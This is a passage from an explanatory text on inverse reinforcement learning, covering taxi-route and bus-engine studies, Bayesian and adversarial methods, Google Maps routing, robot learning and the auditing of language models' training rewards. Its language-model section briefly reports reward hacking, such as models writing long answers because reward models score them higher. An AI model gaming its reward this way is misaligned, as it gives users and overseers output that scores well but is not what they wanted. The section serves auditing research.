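This gradient is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. At $\theta = 0$ the taxi driver's three routes are equally likely, and the expected count is one turn per trip. She averages half a turn, so the gradient is −0.5 and the weight on turns should go down. When the dynamics are deterministic, every local maximum of $L$ is a global maximum, so the observer can follow the gradient until the two counts agree.

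A zero reward no longer explains everything. It makes all paths equally likely, so it fits only an agent who wanders at random.

A city has far too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts with two passes through the road network:

1. Guess the reward weights.
2. Work backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each junction. These sums give the probability of each turn.
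3. Work forwards from the starting point, using these probabilities to find how often the driver should use each road.
4. Multiply these frequencies by the features of the roads to get the expected counts, subtract them from the observed counts, adjust the weights and repeat from step 2.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, collected over 12 weeks and covering more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a deterministic MDP, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 moves between them as actions. Each destination gave a slightly different MDP, but they assumed the same reward weights applied to all. The 22 features counted the miles driven by road type, speed and number of lanes, and the turns of various kinds.

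The researchers divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. For each test trip, the model predicted the most likely route given the starting point and destination.

| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the route predicted |
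|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Softmax at each junction | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The 79% is the average share of a trip's distance that the model got right. It predicted just over half of the trips by the stricter measure in the last column. The improvement over the other models was statistically significant but small. Most of the accuracy comes from taxi drivers tending to take close to the fastest route, which an observer can guess without inferring any preferences. The features also left out the time of day and the weather, so a driver who avoids one road only at rush hour would look inconsistent.

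Taxi drivers are good subjects for a method that assumes the agent knows the true dynamics, because they know where each turn leads and turns almost always have the expected result. Tourists' routes would be harder to interpret, since a tourist may take a slow road because they don't know a better one.

The observer can also use the model to infer where a driver is going. For each possible destination, the observer adds up the exponentiated rewards of all routes to it from the taxi's present position, divides by the same sum from the taxi's starting point, and multiplies by the destination's prior probability. As a taxi drives west, eastern destinations become harder to reach, so their probabilities fall. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the drivers' records to predict the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a partly finished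 trip.

### When actions have uncertain results

The derivation above lets the observer assign any probabilities to the paths. This is harmless if the agent controls where each action leads, but it causes problems if chance also plays a part. The 2008 paper gives an approximation for random dynamics, which multiplies the exponentiated reward of each path by the probability of its chance events. The approximation assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

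The walker's choice between the road and the bridge shows what happens when this assumption fails. Suppose she doesn't mind the bridge ($c = 0$) and rightly believes that it is open half the time. The bridge is worth 9 to her if it is open and −1 if it is closed, for an average of 4, while the road is worth 6. The approximation gives the road a weight of $e^6$ and the bridge a weight of $\tfrac12 e^9 + \tfrac12 e^{-1}$, which is ten times as large. So it predicts that she takes the bridge 91% of the time, even though the bridge is worth less on average.

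Using the approximation to infer her objective from her behaviour gives the wrong objective. If she applies softmax choice to the average values of 6 and 4, she takes the road 88% of the time. An observer who knows exactly what she believes but uses the approximation will conclude that she dislikes the bridge by about 4.3, although she doesn't dislike it at all.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) traces the error to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics to a limited extent. In the approximate model, the bridge is open on almost every trip when the walker takes it, as if wanting to cross helped to open it. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the same error in terms of entropy. The entropy of a whole path comes partly from the agent's choices and partly from chance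 events. Maximising the total favours actions with uncertain results, because they add more entropy from chance events.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, therefore maximised only the entropy of the choices. For states $S_t$ and actions $A_t$, the *causal entropy* is

$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \sum_t H(A_t \mid S_{1:t}, A_{1:t-1}),$$

the uncertainty about each action given only what has happened by the time the agent takes it. The walker can't use the state of the barrier to decide whether to set out for the bridge, because she finds out only when she gets there. The observer holds the transition probabilities fixed and chooses the policy with the highest causal entropy that matches the feature counts. The solution is a softened version of the Bellman equation. The formula for $Q(s,a)$ stays the same, but the value of a state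 and the policy become

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

The agent now averages over chance events in the ordinary way and applies softmax choice to the resulting Q-values. The only change from the usual equation is that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. The two are close when one action is much better than the rest. But if two actions are both worth 6, the softened value is $6 + \log 2$, or about 6.69.

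The algorithm's structure is unchanged. A backward pass computes $Q$ and $V$, a forward pass computes the expected feature counts, and the gradient is still the observed counts minus the expected ones. When each action has only one possible outcome, the causal and ordinary versions give the same results.

Ziebart and colleagues proved that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case error in predicting an agent with these feature counts, where error is measured by the log-probability the policy gives to the agent's actions. They also inferred a cost function from five poor attempts at hovering that they generated in a helicopter simulator. A controller that was optimal for the inferred cost hovered better than the demonstrations. A controller from maximum-margin planning did badly because no cost function made the demonstrations optimal.

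The proof and the test both take the transition probabilities as given and, like most IRL methods, do not account for an agent that has mistaken beliefs about them.

### Bus engines and what the observer cannot see

The economist John Rust had arrived at the same equations in 1987 while studying Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for a fleet of city buses. Zurcher had to decide when to replace each bus's engine. Running costs rise with mileage, while replacing the engine resets the mileage to zero but has a large upfront cost. Rust wanted to infer what Zurcher believed these costs to be from the mileages at which he replaced engines.

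A model in which Zurcher always takes the best action given the mileage can't fit his records, because it implies that he replaces every engine at the same mileage. People make different choices in what looks like the same state. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher saw more than the records contain. One engine might be making a strange noise, or the workshop might be unusually busy that week. Rust wrote the reward for each action as $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ stands for everything Zurcher knew but the observer doesn't.

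Zurcher then simply takes the action with the largest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, and nothing about this is random to him. The observer, who can't see the $\varepsilon$ terms, can only say how likely each action is. Rust assumed that they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. The difference between two such draws follows the logistic distribution, so the probability of replacing the engine is

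$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-[Q(s,\,\text{replace}) - Q(s,\,\text{keep})]/\sigma}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the unseen factors vary. With more than two actions, the formula becomes

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}},$$

which is softmax choice. Daniel McFadden had already used this formula for single decisions in 1973, and Rust extended it to decisions over time. The average value of the best option is $\sigma \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$, up to a constant that the model sets to zero. With $\sigma = 1$, this is the softened value from causal entropy. Two options worth 6 each are together worth 6.69 because on any given day one of them will be a little better than usual, and the agent can take that one.

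Rawat and Rust call the two models nearly isomorphic, but they describe the agent differently. Gleave and Toyer treat the surprising choices as random mistakes, whereas in Rust's model, if Zurcher replaces an engine early, he has a reason that the records don't show. Some work in IRL describes the agent as valuing randomness for its own sake, and Rawat and Rust don't see why a person would. They also mention Matějka and McKay's interpretation, in which choices look random because learning about the options takes effort.

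The descriptions all predict the same frequencies, so records of mileages and replacements can't show which one is right. The difference would matter to someone who wanted to help Zurcher. A checklist might prevent mistakes, but a rule that forced him to replace every engine at the same mileage would make him worse off if he had been responding to strange noises.

Rust's assumptions also require the unseen factors to be independent from one decision to the next, but an engine that is making a strange noise this month will probably still be making it next month. Rawat and Rust call the assumptions restrictive and explain that they greatly reduce the computation needed.

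### Solving the problem repeatedly or only once

Rust estimated his model with a procedure called the *nested fixed point* algorithm. For the bus engines, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Estimate from the records how quickly mileage builds up.
2. Guess the cost of a new engine and how running costs rise with mileage.
3. Solve the softened Bellman equation for these costs, which gives the probability of replacement at each mileage.
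4. Compute how probable this makes Zurcher's recorded choices.
5. Adjust the guess to raise this probability, and repeat from step 3 until it stops rising.

This method has the same inner and outer loops as the one Mombaur and colleagues later used for walking. It uses data efficiently because it maximises the likelihood, but its inner loop has to solve the agent's whole planning problem for every guess. Each step of the usual solution method takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states, so doubling the number of mileage categories makes each step about eight times as slow.

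In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid solving the problem over and over. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula, with $\sigma = 1$, gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

The observed frequencies of two actions therefore reveal the difference between their Q-values. The frequencies also show how the agent will behave later on, so the observer doesn't need to work that out from the costs. The procedure has two steps:

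1. Estimate the probability of replacement at each mileage directly from the records, along with how mileage builds up.
2. Treat these probabilities as Zurcher's policy and compute what he can expect to accumulate after each action, such as future mileage-related costs and new engines. Then find the weights on these quantities that best explain his choices.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the quantities in the second step are the feature expectations of Abbeel and Ng, calculated separately for each state and action. A correction term accounts for the future $\varepsilon$ terms. None of these quantities depend on the weights, so the observer computes them once and then estimates the weights with an ordinary regression for discrete choices.

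However, errors from the first step carry over into the second. Suppose only three engines in the records reached a certain mileage and Zurcher kept all three running. The estimated probability of replacement at that mileage is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the observer has to smooth the estimates. The nested fixed point algorithm works better when data are scarce because its assumptions about costs connect the replacement probability at each mileage to those at all the others.

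In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira combined the two methods. They start with the Hotz-Miller estimates, use the fitted costs to compute better choice probabilities, fit the costs again, and repeat. If the process converges, it gives the same maximum-likelihood estimates as the nested fixed point algorithm, usually with less computation.

All three procedures normally assume rational expectations, which seems reasonable for someone who had been reading odometers for years.

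### A probability for every reward function

The methods so far return a single set of weights, even when others would do almost as well. In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed *Bayesian IRL*, which gives a probability to every reward function instead. The observer begins with a prior $P(r)$, which says how plausible each reward function is before any behaviour has come in. The likelihood $P(D \mid r)$ is the probability of the recorded actions $D$ if $r$ were the agent's reward, again according to softmax choice. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

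$$P(r \mid D) \;\propto\; P(r) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{e^{Q_r(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_r(s,a')/\sigma}}.$$

There are too many reward functions to score them all, so the observer draws a sample from the posterior with a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. A simple version has four steps:

1. Start with any reward function that the prior allows.
2. Change it slightly at random.
3. Solve the MDP for the changed reward function and compute its prior probability times its likelihood.
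4. Move to the changed reward function if this product is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old, and otherwise stay. Repeat from step 2.

After many rounds, the share of time the sampler spends near each reward function approximates that function's posterior probability. An observer who wants to know whether an agent dislikes bridges can count how many of the sampled reward functions penalise them.

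The posterior shows how uncertain the observer should be, but behaviour can't distinguish between two reward functions that predict exactly the same actions. Their likelihoods are equal, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. Choosing a single reward function by another criterion can also amount to choosing a prior. For example, Rawat and Rust report Ramachandran and Amir's finding that Ng and Russell's criterion selects the most probable reward function under a prior in which most rewards are close to zero.

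The Q-values in this likelihood come from the ordinary Bellman equation, so the agent chooses with some randomness now but expects to act perfectly from the next step onwards. This can make the model's predictions differ from those of maximum entropy. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The Bayesian model gives each direction at the first junction a probability of 50%, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each, whereas maximum entropy gives each route a third.

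They regard the uneven split as a flaw, since equally good routes should be equally likely, and in the taxi study the maximum entropy model did predict slightly better than the junction-by-junction one. But the equal split isn't always more realistic. If the two overlapping routes differ only in which side of a small square they pass, most drivers would think of them as one route, and 50% for the separate route seems about right. Economists have known for decades that softmax choice models have a similar problem, because they can predict that more people will travel by bus if half of a city's buses are painted a different colour.

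Computation is the larger obstacle, because every proposed change to the reward function requires solving another MDP. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple settings such as small, discrete MDPs, while neural-network methods had extended maximum causal entropy to much larger ones.

### What the walker's choices imply

Suppose an observer has watched the walker make many trips, and she took the road on 73% of them. The observer knows that reaching the goal is worth 10 to her and that the effort costs 4 by road and 1 by bridge. The bridge is always open, and the observer assumes that she knows this, so $p = 1$. The road is then worth 6 and the bridge $9 - c$, where $c$ is how much she dislikes crossing it. With softmax choice and $\sigma = 1$,

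$$P(\text{road}) = \frac{e^{6}}{e^{6} + e^{9-c}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3-c}}.$$

The logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so by Hotz and Miller's formula the road must be worth 1 more than the bridge. The bridge is therefore worth 5, and $c = 4$.

Maximum entropy gives the same number. The only feature with an unknown weight is crossing the bridge, which she does on 27% of her trips. If the observer starts from $c = 0$, the model predicts that she will cross on 95% of trips. Following the gradient raises $c$ until the predicted share falls to 27%.

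The estimate of $c$ depends on the assumed scale of the randomness, $\sigma$, as well as on $p$. If the observer assumed $\sigma = 2$, the same 73% would mean the road is worth 2 more than the bridge, and $c$ would be 5. The observer also can't tell from the 73% why she sometimes takes the bridge. She may be absent-minded on those days, or she may be in a hurry and have a good reason to put up with the bridge.

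In the Bayesian version, seeing more trips in the same proportion makes the observer more certain of $c$. Suppose the observer has seen 11 trips, 8 of them by road, and initially considered every whole number from 0 to 8 equally likely to be the value of $c$. The posterior probability is 57% for $c = 4$, 22% for 5 and 18% for 3, with about 3% left for the other values. After 110 trips in the same proportion, the probability of $c = 4$ is more than 99.9%.

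These percentages measure only the observer's remaining uncertainty after assuming $p = 1$. If the walker doubts that the bridge is open, further trips will make the observer more certain of the wrong value.

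## Inferring rewards in large problems with unknown dynamics

The methods described so far mostly need a list of states and the probability of every transition. For most physical tasks the observer has neither. A robot arm with seven joints has an angle and a speed at each joint, and dividing each of these 14 quantities into only ten levels gives $10^{14}$ states. Richard Bellman called this growth in the number of states the curse of dimensionality. Rawat and Rust explain that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case, though neural networks may help when the functions involved are smooth enough. From about 2016, researchers working on such problems increasingly used a neural network to compute the reward from a description of the state. They let a machine act and recorded what happened, instead of using a table of transition probabilities.

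### Sampling paths instead of listing them

Maximum entropy IRL makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the observer has to add up these exponentials over all possible paths. In 2016, Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel proposed *guided cost learning*, which estimates the sum from a sample. The machine follows its current policy $\pi$ and records $M$ paths $\zeta_1, \dots, \zeta_M$. In its simplest form, the estimate is

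$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{r(\zeta_j)}}{\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where the product runs over the actions in path $j$. Dividing by it corrects for the machine trying some actions more often than others. The transition probabilities have dropped out. They determine how often a path turns up in the sample, which is also how much it should count in the sum. This treats chance events in the same way as the 2008 approximation, so it can make the same mistake as the observer who thought the walker disliked the bridge.

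The estimate is poor if the policy rarely produces good paths. A robot that waves its arm at random will almost never pour almonds into a cup. Guided cost learning therefore improves the policy and the reward together:

1. Run the current policy and add the resulting paths to the sample.
2. Adjust the reward network to make the demonstrations more probable compared with the sampled paths.
3. Improve the policy for the new reward, and repeat.

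Finn, Levine and Abbeel used this method to teach a real robot to put a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds. For the third step, they fitted simple local models of how the arm responds to commands. The method therefore uses a model of the dynamics, but one learned from the robot's own experience.

### Training a classifier to recognise the expert

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proposed *generative adversarial imitation learning* in the same year. It trains the machine's policy network against a second network, the *discriminator*, which estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the machine. The policy earns a reward for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the expert. As the machine improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences.

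If the expert produces a state-action pair three times as often as the machine, the best discriminator assigns a probability of 0.75 that the pair came from the expert. Once the machine produces every pair as often as the expert does, the best discriminator assigns 0.5 to every pair. The machine then matches the expert on every feature that depends on states and actions, whereas Abbeel and Ng's method matched only the features that a designer had listed.

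This outcome is useless to an observer who wants to know the objective. The discriminator's output served as a reward during training, but it measured only the remaining difference between the expert and the machine, so at the end it is the same for everything the expert does.

### A reward that survives a change of dynamics

In 2018, Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Levine changed the discriminator so that the observer could read a reward from it. Their method, *adversarial IRL*, uses

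$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The observer already knows the machine's policy $\pi$ and trains only $f$. When the machine matches the expert, $D$ is again 0.5 everywhere, but now this requires $e^{f(s,a)}$ to equal $\pi(a \mid s)$, so $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Under softmax choice, this logarithm equals $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, the *advantage* of the action.

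An advantage is risky to use as a reward because it depends on the dynamics. Take the rat whose first lever leads to the right-hand chamber and whose second leads to the left. Suppose it values each step in the right-hand chamber at 1 and each step in the left at 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and softmax choice. The first lever is then worth 0.9 more than the second, and the rat presses it 71% of the time. In both chambers, the observer gets $f = \log 0.71 = -0.34$ for the first lever and $\log 0.29 = -1.24$ for the second. If an engineer swaps where the levers lead and trains a machine on this $f$, the machine will still favour the first lever, which now leads to the left-hand chamber, and will spend most of its time there.

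Fu, Luo and Levine's solution was to split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $g$ depends only on the present state and is meant to be the reward, while $h$ accounts for the value of ending up in a given state. For the rat, moving to the right-hand chamber rather than the left raises $f$ by 0.9, so $h$ must be 1 higher on the right. Since $f$ doesn't depend on where the rat starts, $g - h$ must be the same in both chambers, so $g$ is also 1 higher on the right, which matches the rat's true preference. A machine trained on $g$ in the box with swapped levers will correctly favour the second lever.

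Fu, Luo and Levine proved that this works under three conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state. Kalman's operator, who minds the effort of heating and cooling, doesn't qualify.
- Each action has only one possible result in each state. Otherwise $h(s')$ varies with luck, while the advantage depends on an average.
- The possible moves connect the states closely enough for the observer to separate $g$ from $h$. In the rat's box this holds because both chambers are one step away from either.

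The proof also assumes that training succeeds and that the expert's choices follow the model. The next section covers the conditions for recovering a reward uniquely.

They tested the method by moving the barrier in a simulated maze and by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. In the maze, a machine trained on the inferred reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. With the disabled legs, it scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward, though policies copied directly from the original robot failed completely. In both tests, the expert had been trained in the original environment, so its behaviour was suited to that environment's dynamics.

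### What "model-free" leaves in place

Researchers often call methods like these *model-free*, because the observer never writes down the transition probabilities. Q-learning, a standard way for a machine to improve by trial and error, shows how this is possible. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$, the machine updates its estimate of the Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big].$$

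The small number $\alpha$ sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The Bellman equation sums over all possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Q-learning instead uses the single state that followed, and over many trials the more likely states come up more often. Adversarial methods get information about the dynamics in much the same way.

"Model-free" therefore describes the observer's computation. The observed agent still chose its actions based on what it expected them to do, and Rawat and Rust include this in their definition of IRL. A model-free observer takes the next states from the real environment, so it still assumes that the agent understood that environment.

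When the experimenter swapped the levers without the rat noticing, the observer using Ng and Russell's inequality got the rat's preference backwards. Adversarial IRL gives the same wrong answer. The calculation above is the same with left and right exchanged, so the rat appears to value the left-hand chamber at 1 more than the right. Fu, Luo and Levine's three conditions all hold, so the wrong answer will carry over to any other wiring of the levers.

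### Inferring drivers' preferences in Google Maps

Some problems are enormous but have simple dynamics. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) inferred what drivers want from a route, using a road network with 200 million states. As in the study of Pittsburgh's taxi drivers, a state is a road segment and an action is a move to the next one. The dynamics were known because the map shows which segment each turn leads to.

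The data were trips taken over two weeks by people who had navigation switched on. Removing trips with loops or poor GPS signals left 110 million for training and 10 million for testing. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and covered about 100 segments. The largest reward function had 360 million parameters. Most were corrections, one for each connection in the road network, and a small neural network scored general properties such as travel time, road type and surface.

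They measured how often the highest-reward route was exactly the one the driver took, and how much the two overlapped. For car trips worldwide, the results were:

| Method of choosing the route | Exact matches | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Inferred reward | 49.6% | 72.1% |

The "16–24% improvement in route quality" in the paper's abstract is the relative increase in exact matches over the hand-tuned method. The increase was 15.9% for cars, or about seven percentage points, and 24.1% for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which there were no worldwide data. The study didn't measure whether people arrived sooner or liked their routes better.

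Much of the gain came from the individual corrections. In nine test areas, maximum entropy IRL with a simple linear reward matched 45.2% of car trips, and adding the corrections raised this to 49.2%. The researchers' algorithm, with the full reward function, reached 50.3%, compared with 50.1% for the next best IRL method. They call this difference and a similar one for two-wheelers statistically significant, but the p-values are 0.051 and 0.122, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

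The algorithm applies softmax choice to the first $H$ steps of a route and then assumes that the driver takes the best path. It reduces to methods from the previous section at particular values of $H$, with $H = 0$ giving maximum-margin planning, $H = 1$ giving Bayesian IRL and no limit giving maximum entropy. With $H = 10$, it produced the best results and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may weigh up nearby options and plan the rest of the route only roughly.

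They also found that maximum entropy can fail on a road network because the sum over paths includes routes that loop. If every junction offers three ways to continue, each extra segment triples the number of paths. The sum stays finite only if each segment cuts a path's weight to less than a third, which means a cost above $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Training became unstable when the inferred costs came close to the corresponding limit for the real network.

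One of their examples shows what happens when the observer's map is wrong. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it has a gate, but the gate is never closed. Drivers went through, and the algorithm accounted for this by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. The drivers knew that the road was open and the observer's model implied that it wasn't, so the reward function represented a difference in beliefs as a preference. This helps with recommending routes because the reward corrects for the map's error, but it would mislead anyone who read the rewards as a description of what drivers like. The researchers expect some of the inferred rewards not to reflect true preferences. The drivers also had navigation running, so some of them may simply have been following its advice.

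### Robots that learn their own world model

In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) had robot arms learn to push a block, put a mug on a plate, and pick up an object and place it elsewhere. The robots started with no training, no simulator and no reward. They received recordings of a person operating the robot, which included the observations but not the commands.

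The robot compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and trains a world model on its own experience to predict how this list will change when it moves. A second network learns a reward by scoring the changes in the demonstrations higher than the changes the robot has produced itself, much as a discriminator would. To act, the robot uses the world model to predict the results of several sequences of movements, scores these results with the current reward and value estimates, and favours the best sequences. It continually updates all of these parts.

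Han and colleagues trained each method three times on each task. The table gives the average success rates. "Best" means the best version saved during training, and "last" means the final version.

| Task | Best | Last | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 100% | 62% | 94% |
| Pick and place | 82% | 68% | 12% |
| Mug on plate | 55% | 35% | 34% |

Training for pick-and-place took less than 40 minutes. The lead over behaviour cloning on that task is impressive, because cloning had the operator's commands as well as the observations. But the researchers afterwards picked the version that succeeded most often, which a robot learning on its own could not do. The last version is a safer guide to performance, and on block pushing it did much worse than cloning. A reinforcement learning method that received rewards and commands never succeeded, probably because it needed far more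 practice than the experiment allowed.

Without the world model, the robots never succeeded. With the model but no planning, their success rate on pick-and-place fell to 16%. The model also helped with new tasks. A robot that had learned pick-and-place in one direction and then practised the opposite direction reached 94%, compared with 53% for one that started from scratch.

This model describes what happens when the robot moves but not what the human operator expected to happen, and the method assumes that the demonstrations are optimal. Suppose the operator, like the one in Reddy and colleagues' example, misjudges the arm and regularly pushes the block slightly too far. The recordings show the block ending up too far away, so the inferred reward will favour that position, and a more accurate world model would only help the robot reach it more reliably.

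### Reconstructing the training rewards of language models

Developers often train language models with a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the language model to score well on it. Outsiders usually can't see the reward model. Researchers can use IRL to estimate it from the language model's answers, and they can check how well this works by training a model on a reward they know.

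The mathematics is simpler than for robots. Training usually maximises the reward $R(x,y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the original model $\pi_0$. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi_E(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

If training made one answer ten times as likely as before and another half as likely, their rewards differ by $\beta \log 20$, or about $3\beta$. The term $Z(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt, so an observer can compare the rewards of answers to the same prompt but not to different prompts. The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum.

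In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier to provide the reward. They then looked for a reward function that scores non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original, and, like Ng and Russell, counted violations double. The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, although the abstract gives "up to 85%".

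These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure agreement with toxicity labels, and the inferred rewards agreed with the labels slightly better than the true reward did. An observer can therefore score well without recovering the reward that shaped the model. Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained the original models on the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the true reward. For the larger model, the true reward had barely reduced toxicity (from 23.7% to 22.2%), so matching that result is little evidence that the reward was recovered. They also found eight reward functions that classified text about equally well but differed in whether they mainly rewarded harmless text or punished toxic text. They see this variety as useful because a developer can choose among the functions, but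 it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know which reward the model was trained on.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, responded with a Bayesian version that keeps a probability distribution over rewards. They tested models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, comparing one completion from the trained model with one from the original. The inferred reward scored the trained model's completion higher 75% of the time for a 1-billion-parameter model and 77% for the 8-billion one. When the training reward was for helpfulness, both figures were about 73%. Guessing would give 50%, but even the true reward might not come close to 100%, since the original models often produce harmless text too.

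Bou and colleagues' most useful test was to train a new model on the inferred reward. With the reward inferred from the first of five batches of data, the new model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later batches, it wrote fluently and was about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. The first reward had looked reasonable as a classifier, and its faults appeared only when a model optimised it. They acknowledge the main limits: the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, a classifier stands in for human judgment, and the models are small to medium-sized.

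More recent work uses the formula above directly. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set of answers otherwise produced by the original model. To do this well, the network has to learn how much more likely training made each answer, which gives the reward. In their experiments, the inferred reward correlated with the true one at 0.89 or higher. They then broke the inferred reward down into features to find those that contribute to *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in its reward, for example by writing long answers because the reward model gives them higher scores. *Learning from Failures* (2025) concentrates on pairs of answers that the reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adapts adversarial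 IRL to infer a reward for individual steps of reasoning from experts' written solutions.

The agent's world model hardly comes up in most of these studies because of how they set up the problem. Bou and colleagues treat a prompt as the state and the whole completion as a single action that ends the episode, so there are no dynamics for the language model to be wrong about. That is reasonable for toxicity, which is a property of the text itself, but less so when a model gives a user bad directions. The model may have learned that confident answers earn more reward, or it may be mistaken about where the station is, and a method that can only adjust the reward will attribute both errors to the reward.

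## What stays ambiguous when the agent's world model is known

Suppose an observer has unlimited data on an agent's behaviour and knows how the agent turns values into choices, how much it discounts the future and what it believes about the world. Suppose also that those beliefs are correct. No real observer has this much information, but the case is useful because more data of the same kind cannot reveal anything that is still unknown.

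### One free number for every state

With softmax choice and $\sigma = 1$, Hotz and Miller's formula gives the differences between the Q-values in a state but not their level, because adding 100 to every Q-value in the state leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

With $N$ states and $m$ actions, the observer must find $Nm$ rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they supply only $m - 1$ independent numbers per state. That leaves $N$ numbers free, one for each state.

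Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that these free numbers are the values of the states. Under softmax choice, $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Writing out $Q$ and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

The observer knows everything on the right except $V$. Replacing $V$ with any function $v$ gives a reward that produces the observed policy. For this reward, $r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$ equals $\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. The logarithm of the sum of its exponentials over actions is $v(s) + \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)$, which equals $v(s)$ because the probabilities sum to one. So $v$ solves the softened Bellman equation for this reward, and since that equation has only one solution, $v$ is the agent's value function and $\pi$ is its policy.

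The easiest choice is $v = 0$, which gives $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. An agent with this reward expects zero value from every state, so it prefers some actions to others but doesn't care where they lead. Unlike a zero reward, this one fits any softmax agent perfectly. A woman who saves money every month may be planning to buy a house, or she may enjoy saving. An observer who takes $\log \pi$ as her reward would conclude that she enjoys saving, even if she is doing it to buy the house.

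### Potential shaping

All the rewards that fit are related by *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and add

$$\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. The agent receives a bonus for arriving in a state and pays it back when it leaves. Over a whole trajectory, each bonus cancels against the next repayment:

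$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

What remains depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does. Every Q-value in state $s$ therefore falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and the differences between actions stay as they were. This holds for an agent that always takes the best action and for one that uses softmax choice. (If the task ends, the final state must have a potential of zero, because the agent never leaves it to pay the bonus back.)

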